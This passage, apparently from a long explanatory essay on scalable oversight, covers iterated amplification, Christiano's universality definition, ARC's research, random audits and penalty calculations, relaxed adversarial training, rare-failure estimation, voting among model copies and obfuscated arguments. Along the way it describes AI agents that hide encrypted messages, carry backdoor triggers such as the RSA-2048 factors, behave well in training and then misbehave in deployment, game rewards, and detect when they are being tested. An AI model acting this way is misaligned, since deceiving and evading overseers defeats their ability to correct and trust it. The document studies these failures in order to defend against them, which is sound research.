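In his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested that the agent and a second system that explains its actions could share weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. If A(2) had learned to notice odd spacing, the explaining system would contain the same pattern and could mention it. This addresses the worry that the overseer might never rediscover what the agent learned in training.

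But an explaining system that has the knowledge may not report it truthfully. Training rewards some explanations over others, and an overseer that can't check them will reward the ones that sound right. If the agent rejected a module because of its spacing, the false explanation "I rejected this module because of its error handler" might get as much reward as the true one. Shared weights make honest explanations possible, but they don't ensure that training rewards them more than plausible false ones.

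The overseer could instead look at the agent's thought process directly. Arbital notes that this would give the overseer all the agent's information, so its scores could be as well informed as the agent's own judgement. The cat picture would no longer be a problem if the overseer could watch the agent choose a message and encrypt it. But the overseer would have to understand how the agent's mind works, which is difficult because a neural network's internal activity consists of long lists of unlabeled numbers. Arbital describes a solution that assumes little about how the agent is built as preferable, but doesn't offer one.

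### Universality

Explanations, shared weights and access to internal activity can all inform the overseer, but none of them defines when it knows enough. Christiano tried to define this in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Roughly, an overseer is universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation, including the agent it has to inspect. He wrote that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, an idealised form of the amplified team, has this property. In HCH, a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

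A neural network has no explicit list of beliefs, so the definition covers every belief that any reasonable method would ascribe to it. An observer might question the network, or assume it is trying to win at chess and infer its beliefs from its moves. An observer could also look at which facts the network's behaviour depends on. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number, but would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime. The overseer's own beliefs are the answers it gives.

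Christiano didn't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because that is impossible. Even someone who learns a true fact will usually revise a few of their other estimates in the wrong direction. His definition relies on a judge with beliefs of their own. Write E for the judge's expectations, E_B for the overseer's and E_A for those ascribed to the agent. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if

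E[X | Φ(E_B, E_A)] = E[E_B[X] | Φ(E_B, E_A)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the judge learns about what the overseer and the agent believe, the judge still expects the overseer's estimate of X to be right on average.

Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a module leaks passwords at 0.1, but a study of A(2)'s internal activity suggests that A(2) puts it at 0.9. If the overseer dominates A(2), a judge who hears both numbers stays at 0.1, because the overseer has already taken account of whatever led A(2) to 0.9. A judge who would move to 0.5 must think that A(2) may know something the overseer missed.

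In the comments, Christiano applied the idea to an agent that designs a computer with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. If the backdoor would work, an overseer that dominates the agent knows about it. The agent could still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the overseer reasonably considers silly but that turns out to be true. Universality is supposed to remove only the agent's expected advantage, so some tricks may still work.

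Whether an overseer counts as universal also depends on who the judge is, because the overseer has to know every fact that the judge knows. An overseer that Alice considers universal might not satisfy Christiano unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. He considered this a flaw in the definition and hoped for a better one based on justified belief.

Christiano worried most about programs that work for reasons nobody understands. He described one that fills in a large table of numbers, subject to mathematical constraints, and reads from one corner a forecast of whether the stock market will rise. The overseer can learn from the program's record that the forecasts are good. But the rest of the table may contain other accurate information about the world, and the overseer can't use it without discovering which fact each row represents. Christiano hoped that finding this translation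 would be not much harder than finding the program, and called the discussion "pretty speculative". He was more hopeful about an agent that designs new ways of reasoning for itself, because an overseer that understood why the agent trusted the new method could trust it for the same reasons.

A good record is weak evidence if the process behind it is aimed at gaining the overseer's trust. One reader argued that, after any number of successful checks, a process that gives true answers only when the overseer can check them might be almost as likely as one that always gives true answers. Christiano questioned the even odds and replied that the first kind of process is catastrophic only if it uses the unchecked cases to push the whole system off course. But he agreed that a process that gives true answers now in order to exploit the overseer's trust later is a hard case, because the overseer can't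 detect the plan from its output.

Christiano listed several practical ways to make an overseer universal, including training it jointly with the agent, letting it consult individual training examples, and giving it tools for seeing what the agent is thinking. He thought none would plausibly succeed without some additional mechanism. The definition is useful mainly because it sets a standard for such tools. They must reveal anything the agent knows that would change a well-informed judge's mind, including things nobody has thought to look for.

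### The theoretical work in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, became known for its work on a closely related problem, later named eliciting latent knowledge. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, describes the current programme. ARC hopes to watch a model's training, identify each new structure as it forms, and use this knowledge to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, without needing to have seen a single catastrophic failure.

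ARC's estimates are meant to be "mechanistic", which rules out assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The post illustrates this with the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 550 score +1 and 450 score −1, ordinary sampling gives an average of 0.1 because it assumes that the other numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimate presumes at the start that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another, so the 1,000 checks move it only to about 0.0000001. Similarly, an agent's good behaviour on every input tested would not count as evidence about its behaviour on the rest, so the evidence would have to come from how the agent works.

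Watching the training matters because a finished network might be impossible to read. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. An overseer in iterated amplification is at least well placed to follow ARC's plan, since it supplies the training signal from the start.

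ARC has made progress on the estimates with an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. But this holds on average over networks with random weights, which lack the kind of structure that a flaw in a trained agent would have. According to the post, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate.

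Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the programme closest to informed oversight. It would show whether an output looks good for the right reasons, so it could distinguish an original story from a copied one with the same score. According to the post, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

### Turning internal activity into text

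Other groups are building tools that show part of what a model knows, without waiting for a full theory. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on more immediate safety problems. Lindsey described a similar shift by Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months.

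Models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they are thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An overseer that relies on what the agent writes will therefore miss more of what the agent knows, so tools that read the agent's internal activity are more urgently needed.

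*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language. One model turns a list of internal numbers from the target model into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target, so they begin with its knowledge, much as Christiano hoped shared weights would allow. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately, which is harder when the description leaves out something important, so the tool can improve without a person who already knows the right answer.

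Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, and they supported these findings with other methods. A different kind of tool picks out individual concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In the October progress report *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, mostly because it discards noisy data.

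A translation can still be wrong or incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A small but crucial detail, such as a plan to approve one vendor's files unexamined, might add so little to the list of numbers that leaving it out would hardly affect the score. The two models could also come to use words in a private sense that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader, rather like the message in the cat picture.

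## Random audits, penalties and the search for rare failures

Even with tools that turn an agent's internal activity into text, the overseer can't study everything the agent does. Suppose A(2) gives a million verdicts during training, and a thorough check of one verdict, including the reasoning behind it, takes an hour of H's time and the work of 20 copies of A(1). Checking every verdict would take H about 500 working years, and checking 1% would take five.

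Christiano's scheme therefore relies on audits, which are thorough, resource-intensive checks of randomly chosen actions. In the version that *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes, the overseer questions the agent about an action in as much detail as it likes, as a tax auditor would question a company about its expenses. If any of the agent's justifications seem subversive, the overseer punishes it extremely harshly. Honest explanations should then be the easiest way to earn reward, because false ones would have to hold up under questioning. According to the FAQ, nothing guarantees this, and the audits must be thorough and frequent enough.

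### How large the penalty has to be

Let p be the share of actions that the overseer audits, and d the chance that an audit of a bad action reveals what is wrong with it. The agent then pays for a bad action with probability pd. If the action gains the agent g when it goes undetected and costs it P when the overseer detects it, its expected value is

(1 − pd)g − pdP

An agent that maximises its expected reward will avoid the action if this is below zero, which requires

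P > g(1 − pd)/(pd)

| Audit rate p | Detection rate d | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 | more than 99g |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | more than 999g |
| 1% | 0% | none | no penalty is enough |

A larger penalty can make up for an overseer that often misses a problem, but not for one that never notices it. For example, if the overseer can't tell a clean cat picture from one that contains an encrypted message, a larger penalty for hidden messages doesn't help.

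Large penalties also make false accusations more harmful. Suppose audits catch 10% of the bad actions they examine but also flag 1% of the innocent ones. The penalty must then exceed 1,110g to make a bad action worse for the agent than an innocent one, and an innocent agent receives it on average once in every 10,000 actions. If audits flagged innocent actions as often as bad ones, no penalty would deter bad actions.

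### Improbable oversight

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* turns this reasoning into a training rule. The rule follows Jeremy Bentham's 1789 principle that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. The overseer makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, so any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward.

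In the case of the agent that can copy from a library of 10 million stories, the overseer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the source, and an undetected copy earns 9 points. Under the rule, the penalty must therefore exceed 89,991 points. This works even for an overseer that isn't good at finding sources, as long as it samples from a collection that always contains something that would expose the copying.

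For other kinds of deception, Saunders suggests showing the overseer random parts of the agent's memory, or even random strings of text, as hints. Random strings could in principle expose the encrypted cat picture, because one possible string is the key. But a random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, so the penalty would have to be about that many times the gain to deter the agent. Saunders also notes that some strings might convince the overseer that innocent actions are forbidden.

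Harsh penalties can distort the behaviour of an agent that isn't sure whether it is breaking a rule. For example, an agent that hasn't read the whole library might unknowingly write an essay that resembles one of the books. If it can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post, it will prefer the blog post because fewer books are likely to resemble the result, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. It also has a reason to prefer actions for which any faults would be hard for the overseer to find.

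Saunders would correct this by adjusting the penalty to the odds of detecting each violation, but the overseer rarely knows those odds. Deliberately underestimating them would still deter known violations but would only partly remove the distortion.

### When the penalty never arrives

These calculations describe an agent that knows about the audits and weighs the odds, whereas training changes an agent in response to the rewards and penalties it actually receives.

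Suppose A(2) has a flaw that shows in 1 of 100,000 cases. A million training episodes will contain about 10 instances, and an overseer that audits 1% of episodes will catch 0.1 of them on average, even if no audit misses. In roughly nine training runs out of ten, the overseer never penalises the flaw, and training reinforces it about ten times. If the agent gains g from each instance, a penalty of 1,000g would make the flaw a net loss on average over many runs, but a developer who carries out one run will probably never see the penalty applied. A larger penalty wouldn't change those odds. For a 95% chance of catching at least one instance, the overseer would need to audit about 300,000 episodes, or 30% of the total.

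An agent could in principle fear audits it has never experienced, if it knew the audit policy and cared about the penalty. But an agent that behaves well only out of fear isn't corrigible in Christiano's sense. It would misbehave whenever it thought an audit was unlikely enough, and would have no reason to tell the overseer about gaps in the audits. If it passed its audits, copies of it would help audit the next agent.

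Fear of a penalty also has no effect on flaws the agent doesn't know about. The A(2) that approves one vendor's files without examining them may not recognise this as a shortcut the overseer would object to. The overseer can address such a flaw only after finding it.

### What a clean record is worth

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger works out how much reassurance a clean record provides. Suppose an agent has behaved acceptably in n training cases and will now face m new ones from exactly the same mix. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before training, the chance of at least one failure in the new cases is

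m/(n + m + 1)

After a million training cases without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 cases and 50% over the next million. These figures assume that the overseer would have noticed every failure in training. Irreversible harm is much less likely if it takes several failures to cause it.

The formula also requires that the agent be unable to tell training from deployment, which is hard to ensure when it is looking for differences. Hubinger uses Christiano's example of an agent that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had publicly factored at the time. The overseer can't produce such an input, so the agent's record stays perfect until someone publishes the factors. More simply, an agent could wait to misbehave until a date after training ends.

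Suppose an agent can't tell training from deployment, but wants to get through a million training cases without misbehaving and then misbehave at least once in a million deployed cases. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, about 0.7 times per million cases on average. It then has a 50% chance of getting through training and, if it does, a 50% chance of misbehaving afterwards.

### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

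Some checks provide a guarantee without penalties or assumptions about motives. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol in which a person uses a series of small checks to decide whether to accept a language model's claim. Each check must have a known minimum chance of detecting a false claim, however the model answers.

One of their examples is the claim that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If the schedule breaks any of them, checking one at random will find a violation at least 1% of the time. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it only after enough passed checks that a false claim would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

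If the person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a false claim's probability of passing any one check can be as high as 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. It takes 332 checks to guarantee that a false claim has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Zhang and colleagues allow the person only 20 checks, so this method can't certify the schedule.

This protocol and the audits in iterated amplification both use random checks. But the protocol's guarantee depends on a complete list of what could be wrong, which the person draws up before questioning the model. H has no such list for A(2)'s dispositions. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, and the claim that A(2) is corrigible is one of these. An overseer could still use random checks to show that A(2) rarely fails on a particular mix of cases, but for the flaw that shows in 1 of 100,000 cases,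 this still takes about 300,000 checks.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random checks are wasteful when failures are rare, so in 2018 Christiano also considered ways to look for failures deliberately. He was mainly interested in malign failures, in which an agent uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. He discussed adversarial training, verification and transparency, and thought all three were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the agent.

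In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the agent fail, and the agent then trains on them. An adversary for A(2) might write thousands of leaking modules in different styles until one with the vendor's notice got through. The overseer still has to recognise the failures the adversary finds, which requires informed oversight. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried a simple version with human adversaries, who used a software tool to look for descriptions of injuries that a text filter would miss.

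The adversary can't show that no failures remain, however long it searches. Christiano imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. The world is far more complicated than any training process, so it will produce situations the adversary never tried.

Verification aims to prove that no input makes the agent misbehave. The proof needs a precise definition of misbehaviour, and nobody can write one for a failure of corrigibility. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. The overseer's judgement would then have to be right in every case the proof covers, which is a much stricter requirement than audits impose. A reader of the proposal also expected the proof to require far more of these judgements than training does.

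With transparency tools, the overseer looks inside the agent for anything that would cause harm under different conditions. If Christiano is right that machinery for treachery has to be tied to useful machinery, the overseer can look for the treacherous machinery while the agent handles ordinary cases. But he warned against repeatedly training away whatever the tools reveal, because this might remove only the failures the overseer can understand. He thought developers with any doubts about their methods should treat the discovery of a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

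### Judging situations that nobody can construct

Ordinary adversarial training can't expose the RSA-2048 agent, because the adversary would have to factor the number. Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, only asks the adversary to describe a situation. The overseer then judges how the agent would behave in it, using what it knows about how the agent works. The penalty for a description D is

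Pr(D occurs in deployment) × Pr(the agent behaves unacceptably, given D)

The adversary looks for the description with the highest penalty, and training changes the agent to reduce it.

Suppose the adversary proposes "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer thinks there is a 1% chance of this happening. It has found the trigger inside the agent, so it puts the chance of misbehaviour on such an input at 95%, and the penalty is the product, 0.0095. For an agent that the overseer can't read at all, the adversary can propose "the input is an ordinary module", which fits nearly every case. If the overseer can't rule out a 5% chance of misbehaviour, the penalty is about 0.05. The unreadable agent gets the larger penalty even though the overseer has found nothing wrong with it. Hubinger intends this, because the overseer should be uncertain by default and be reassured only by an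 agent that it can see into.

This approach would catch a rare flaw before it appears, but only under demanding conditions. The overseer's probabilities must be accurate even for situations it can't sample, and an unsafe agent must not be able to convince the overseer that it is safe. Hubinger thinks the hardest condition is that there must be a capable agent that is not too difficult to find and is transparent enough for the overseer to become confident that it is safe. If no method can make an agent that transparent, Hubinger thinks the proposal has little chance of working.

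The overseer also consists largely of copies of the agent or an earlier version of it, so it could share the flaw it is looking for. Hubinger suggests using an old, trusted version to inspect saved copies from training, find where the unacceptable behaviour began, and retrain from just before that point. By repeatedly halving the range, the overseer could search 1,000 saved copies with about ten inspections. But this works only if the trusted version can still recognise the flaw in the newer copies.

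In the later overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger distinguishes this kind of training from regular inspections that don't affect the agent's score. Inspections alone put less pressure on the agent to fool the overseer, but ordinary training may never produce an agent transparent enough to pass them. Training on the overseer's verdict encourages transparency, but, as Christiano warned, it may remove only the failures that the overseer can understand.

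### Rare failures in current models

Adversarial training for language models mostly targets more likely failures. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) concentrates on prompts that naturally go with harmful responses, on the grounds that prompts very unlikely to produce harm are less informative. This focus makes sense for a developer with a limited budget who wants to stop users from bypassing a model's safety training, but it would do little about a flaw that depends on an obscure trigger.

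*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains one model to produce outputs that score badly and the main model to avoid them. The adversary learned to give harmful replies to harmful prompts, but its replies to ordinary prompts tended towards nonsense. Because it was trained to find low-scoring outputs, it could find a subtle failure only if the scoring system already gave that failure a low score.

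Other researchers have tried to estimate how often a model fails, including at rates too low for random testing to measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on small models with one to four layers. They chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured those probabilities with about 4 billion samples, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that made the output likely, then corrected for the search. Like adversarial training, these methods fail when the search can't find such an input. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity was less accurate but better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because, like the estimates ARC hopes for, it doesn't need an example of the failure.

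*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that searches for rare failures in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts with the worst results and looks for even worse ones nearby. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, five stages reach behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. The method can estimate a failure's probability with as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the failures were excessively long or repetitive answers, which come in degrees. An agent with a hidden trigger may behave perfectly until the trigger appears, so the search would have no slightly bad answers to follow. The estimates also apply to an artificial mix of prompts, not real use.

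Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took past conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, aiming to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000. A flaw that shows in 1 of 100,000 cases would fall below that threshold. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. More conversations would help to reveal rarer flaws, but a person or a model would still have to recognise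 the misbehaviour in the replies.

Real conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In the constructed scenarios of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most models considered in a majority of runs whether the internet services they were using were simulated. All of them except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than simulated. But a model that considers this could behave differently depending on its conclusion, and an overseer that sees only its behaviour in tests would not detect the difference.

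## Whether combining many copies makes a better inspector

How well audits work depends on how likely the overseer is to recognise a bad action when it examines one. Adding copies of A(n) gives the overseer more hours of labour to use for inspection, but this helps it find more flaws only if the copies make different mistakes and can divide the inspection between them.

### Voting and searching

A large team starts with a disadvantage because it has more members who can go wrong. Suppose each member does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a single lapse spoils the result. H and 20 copies of A(0) then spoil 2.1% of their reviews. If each new agent fails as often as the team it learned from, the failure rate rises to 34% in the second round, when the team is equivalent to 421 of the original members, and to over 99.9% in the third.

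In 2016, Christiano proposed to counter this with reliability amplification, which combines several mostly reliable agents into a more reliable group. Three agents discuss a task, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals to approve. If lapses are independent, two of the three will lapse together about 3 times in a million. In the best case, where the two good agents always recognise a bad proposal, replacing every team member with three agents would cut the third-round failure rate to about 2.5%. This requires three times as many agents, and each has less time to think because it also has to argue.

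Majority voting can improve inspection in the same way. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of recognising a flaw. The table shows how often a majority recognises it, first when the judges' errors are independent and then when 10% of flaws are invisible to every judge.

| Judges | Independent errors | 10% of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
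| 11 | 98.8% | 89.95% |

In the last column, adding votes never raises the result above 90%. Voting can even make detection worse. If each judge recognises a certain kind of flaw only 30% of the time, a majority of eleven recognises it 8% of the time.

When a team can confirm what its searchers find, it needs only one of them to find a flaw, not a majority. Suppose 100 copies independently look for a password leak, and each has a 5% chance of finding it. A majority vote would almost certainly miss the leak. But if H can confirm a report by running the code and watching a password leave the company, the team finds the leak 99.4% of the time. Confirmation also removes false alarms, which would otherwise be common. If each searcher wrongly reports 2% of clean modules, 100 searchers will produce at least one false report for 87% of them.

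Combining many copies helps most with flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm. A leak is one such flaw. But a tendency to tell H only what H wants to hear is much harder to confirm, so the team may have to rely on votes.

Christiano also pointed out that voting only works if good agents can agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random without being able to judge the others' choices, a vote can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. The agents must also be about equally capable. Two friendly humans can't safely outvote a malicious superintelligence, because it can influence how they vote.

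### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model have the same weights, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Random variation may lead one copy to try a line of reasoning that another doesn't, but it won't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

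similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%. Averaging the votes of any number of judges this similar reduces random error no further than averaging two independent judges would. The full measure also takes account of the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

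Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to thousands of exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation arose because the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

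This is a serious problem for iterated amplification, because A(n+1) learns from the answers of the copies that will inspect it. If the copies of A(1) classify odd spacing as harmless, A(2) will probably learn to do the same, and the copies will not flag those verdicts as wrong.

A developer could add inspectors built from unrelated models, but this may help less over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that similarity caused the judges' bias. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

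### Attacks and the size of the pieces

Some inputs, which Christiano calls attacks, make an agent misbehave every time. An example is a clever argument that persuades an agent to sabotage its team. If ten copies of the agent see the same argument, all ten become saboteurs, so voting doesn't help.

Security amplification tries to make the team harder to attack than any of its members by splitting every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Christiano suggested measuring the complexity of a question Q as

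k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the chance that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random would produce Q. "When did the war end?" has low complexity because it comes up in the course of answering many larger questions. If the simplest attack on one person has complexity 40, and the team splits every question until each piece is below 40, no member ever sees an attack. Anything that corrupts the team as a whole must then be more complex than 40. A team built from such teams should be harder still to attack.

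The pieces would have to be very small. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 100 million questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but not a set of 10³⁰. Specifying one question takes about 27 bits for the smaller set and 100 for the larger, which is at most a short sentence. He thought red teams could test 100 million questions. Without a more efficient search, though, ten people trying one every 30 seconds would get through only about 2 million a year.

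Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's posts had often confused. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and reads as much as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only tiny pieces and passes larger pieces along without reading them. A low-bandwidth overseer could in principle be replaced by a table of their answers to every possible piece. Saunders thought Christiano's approach needed this kind of overseer, because one corrupted copy of a high-bandwidth overseer could corrupt the others.

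Much of what people know is hard to apply when a task is split into small pieces. Someone fluent in French can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If a team translates the sentence but no member may read all of it, the team loses this skill and eventually has to work from a dictionary. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that corrigibility might be similar. People may recognise that a request would take control away from the user only when they see the whole request and know the user's situation. A team that splits this judgement into small questions may be unable to use what its members know about being corrigible.

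Christiano took the objection seriously. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he gave half of it to Dai. He still planned to split tasks, accepting that the overseer would lose some abilities. He hoped that enough copies could still reach good answers by reasoning and use outside expertise when they needed it. This is more convincing for translation than for corrigibility, because copies that have lost the ability to translate French can use a dictionary, but they have no similar reference for whether an action would undermine their user's control.

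Eric Langlois, who also received $3,000, argued that showing each member only a small piece might protect individual members but not the team as a whole. A system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run any program, so a malicious input could make the team carry out a harmful program through individually harmless steps. Hackers already do something similar in return-oriented programming, where they chain together fragments of a program's own code to make it do something new. Langlois also cited Saunders's point that members who see less may find it harder to notice and avoid such inputs.

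This is a problem for an inspector, because large pieces expose each copy to anything A(n+1) writes to influence its overseer, but smaller ones may not show the pattern that would reveal a flaw.

### What an inspection looks like in pieces

Some inspections are easy to split. If one function prints a password, the copy that reads the function can report it. Flaws that involve several functions are harder to find this way. The 400,000-line program has about 8,000 functions, which make 32 million pairs and 85 billion groups of three, so checking every combination is infeasible. The team in the earlier example avoided this by having each copy summarise what its function did with passwords, which let H connect the login function with the error handler. But the summaries were useful because H already knew to ask about passwords.

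Inspecting an agent's dispositions raises the same difficulty. Checking existing verdicts won't expose the A(2) that approves any file with a certain vendor's notice, even if 1,000 copies of A(1) share the work. Once someone suspects the notice, the copies can easily divide the testing, with each adding a leak to a different file with the notice and seeing whether A(2) catches it. The copies can also each propose a different trigger, and H can confirm a correct guess with an experiment. Many copies help a great deal with this flaw, provided at least one of them thinks of the notice.

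A flaw might instead consist of many small choices, such as always describing risks in slightly reassuring terms. Each report could be defensible on its own, and H might notice the pattern only after reading hundreds of them. A copy could summarise the reports, but its summary might be slightly reassuring too. Armstrong pointed out that whoever summarises information for H has great influence over H's decisions and can mislead H without saying anything false.

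### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky doubts that the good intentions of a team's members affect work that none of them understands. He compares the team to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole carries on a conversation in Chinese. The person's taste in food doesn't affect what the room orders from a restaurant, because the person doesn't know that it is ordering. Yudkowsky calls Christiano's team a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" because each member may work for only one day, passing questions along without seeing the overall task.

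Yudkowsky's main example was Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. Suppose each member of a team starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky didn't see how the team could invent the method unless its members were blindly running a program that contained the understanding they lacked. They could then be perfectly honest and still not know whether the program was using the method for good or evil. If the team worked by searching for whatever its members would approve, he expected the search to find ways of manipulating them.

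Christiano agreed that amplification fails if the team runs a harmful optimisation process without realising it, so he wanted to combine agents without introducing one. But he thought people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He saw the dispute as mainly about whether thinking can be split into parts, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks where his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed.

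Avoiding harmful optimisation takes some skill. H might divide "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action best serves those values?" Together, these questions make the team optimise for its own idea of the user's values, which may be wrong, though both questions look harmless. H would need to know that this division is dangerous. Christiano expected people to make such judgements correctly only after more theoretical progress on what makes a system incorrigible.

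The objection is particularly important for inspection. A team can carry out a calculation correctly without understanding its purpose, but it can't find a flaw in A(n+1) unless some member recognises it as a flaw. If the harm becomes visible only when many reports are combined, someone has to combine them and understand the result.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

A team may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the error. Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020 while studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Like iterated amplification, debate breaks a large claim into smaller ones. In their experiments, the debaters were people arguing about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose mistake the honest debater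 couldn't find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A large number x that is the product of two unknown primes gives an example. A quick test shows that x has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. A dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller prime into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters know that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater picks a range, the dishonest one can divide it into ten again. After three rounds, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having followed the error.

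The judge can't reject every argument that might contain a hidden error, because long, honest arguments might contain one too. Almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct, whether the argument is honest or not. Random checks only help when a false conclusion would require many errors. If at least 100 of 1,000 steps would have to be wrong, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding an error, compared with 3% if one wrong step is enough.

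Barnes explained that in iterated amplification, the equivalent is a set of subquestions that includes some the agent can't answer. The agent's wrong answers then feed into the final answer, and the overseer may have to expand the whole tree of subquestions to notice the errors. Suppose A(2) says that a program is safe and supports this with 8,000 plausible claims, one for each function. The copies of A(1) might have good reason to suspect that the program leaks and still not know which claim to challenge.

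### Prover-estimator debate

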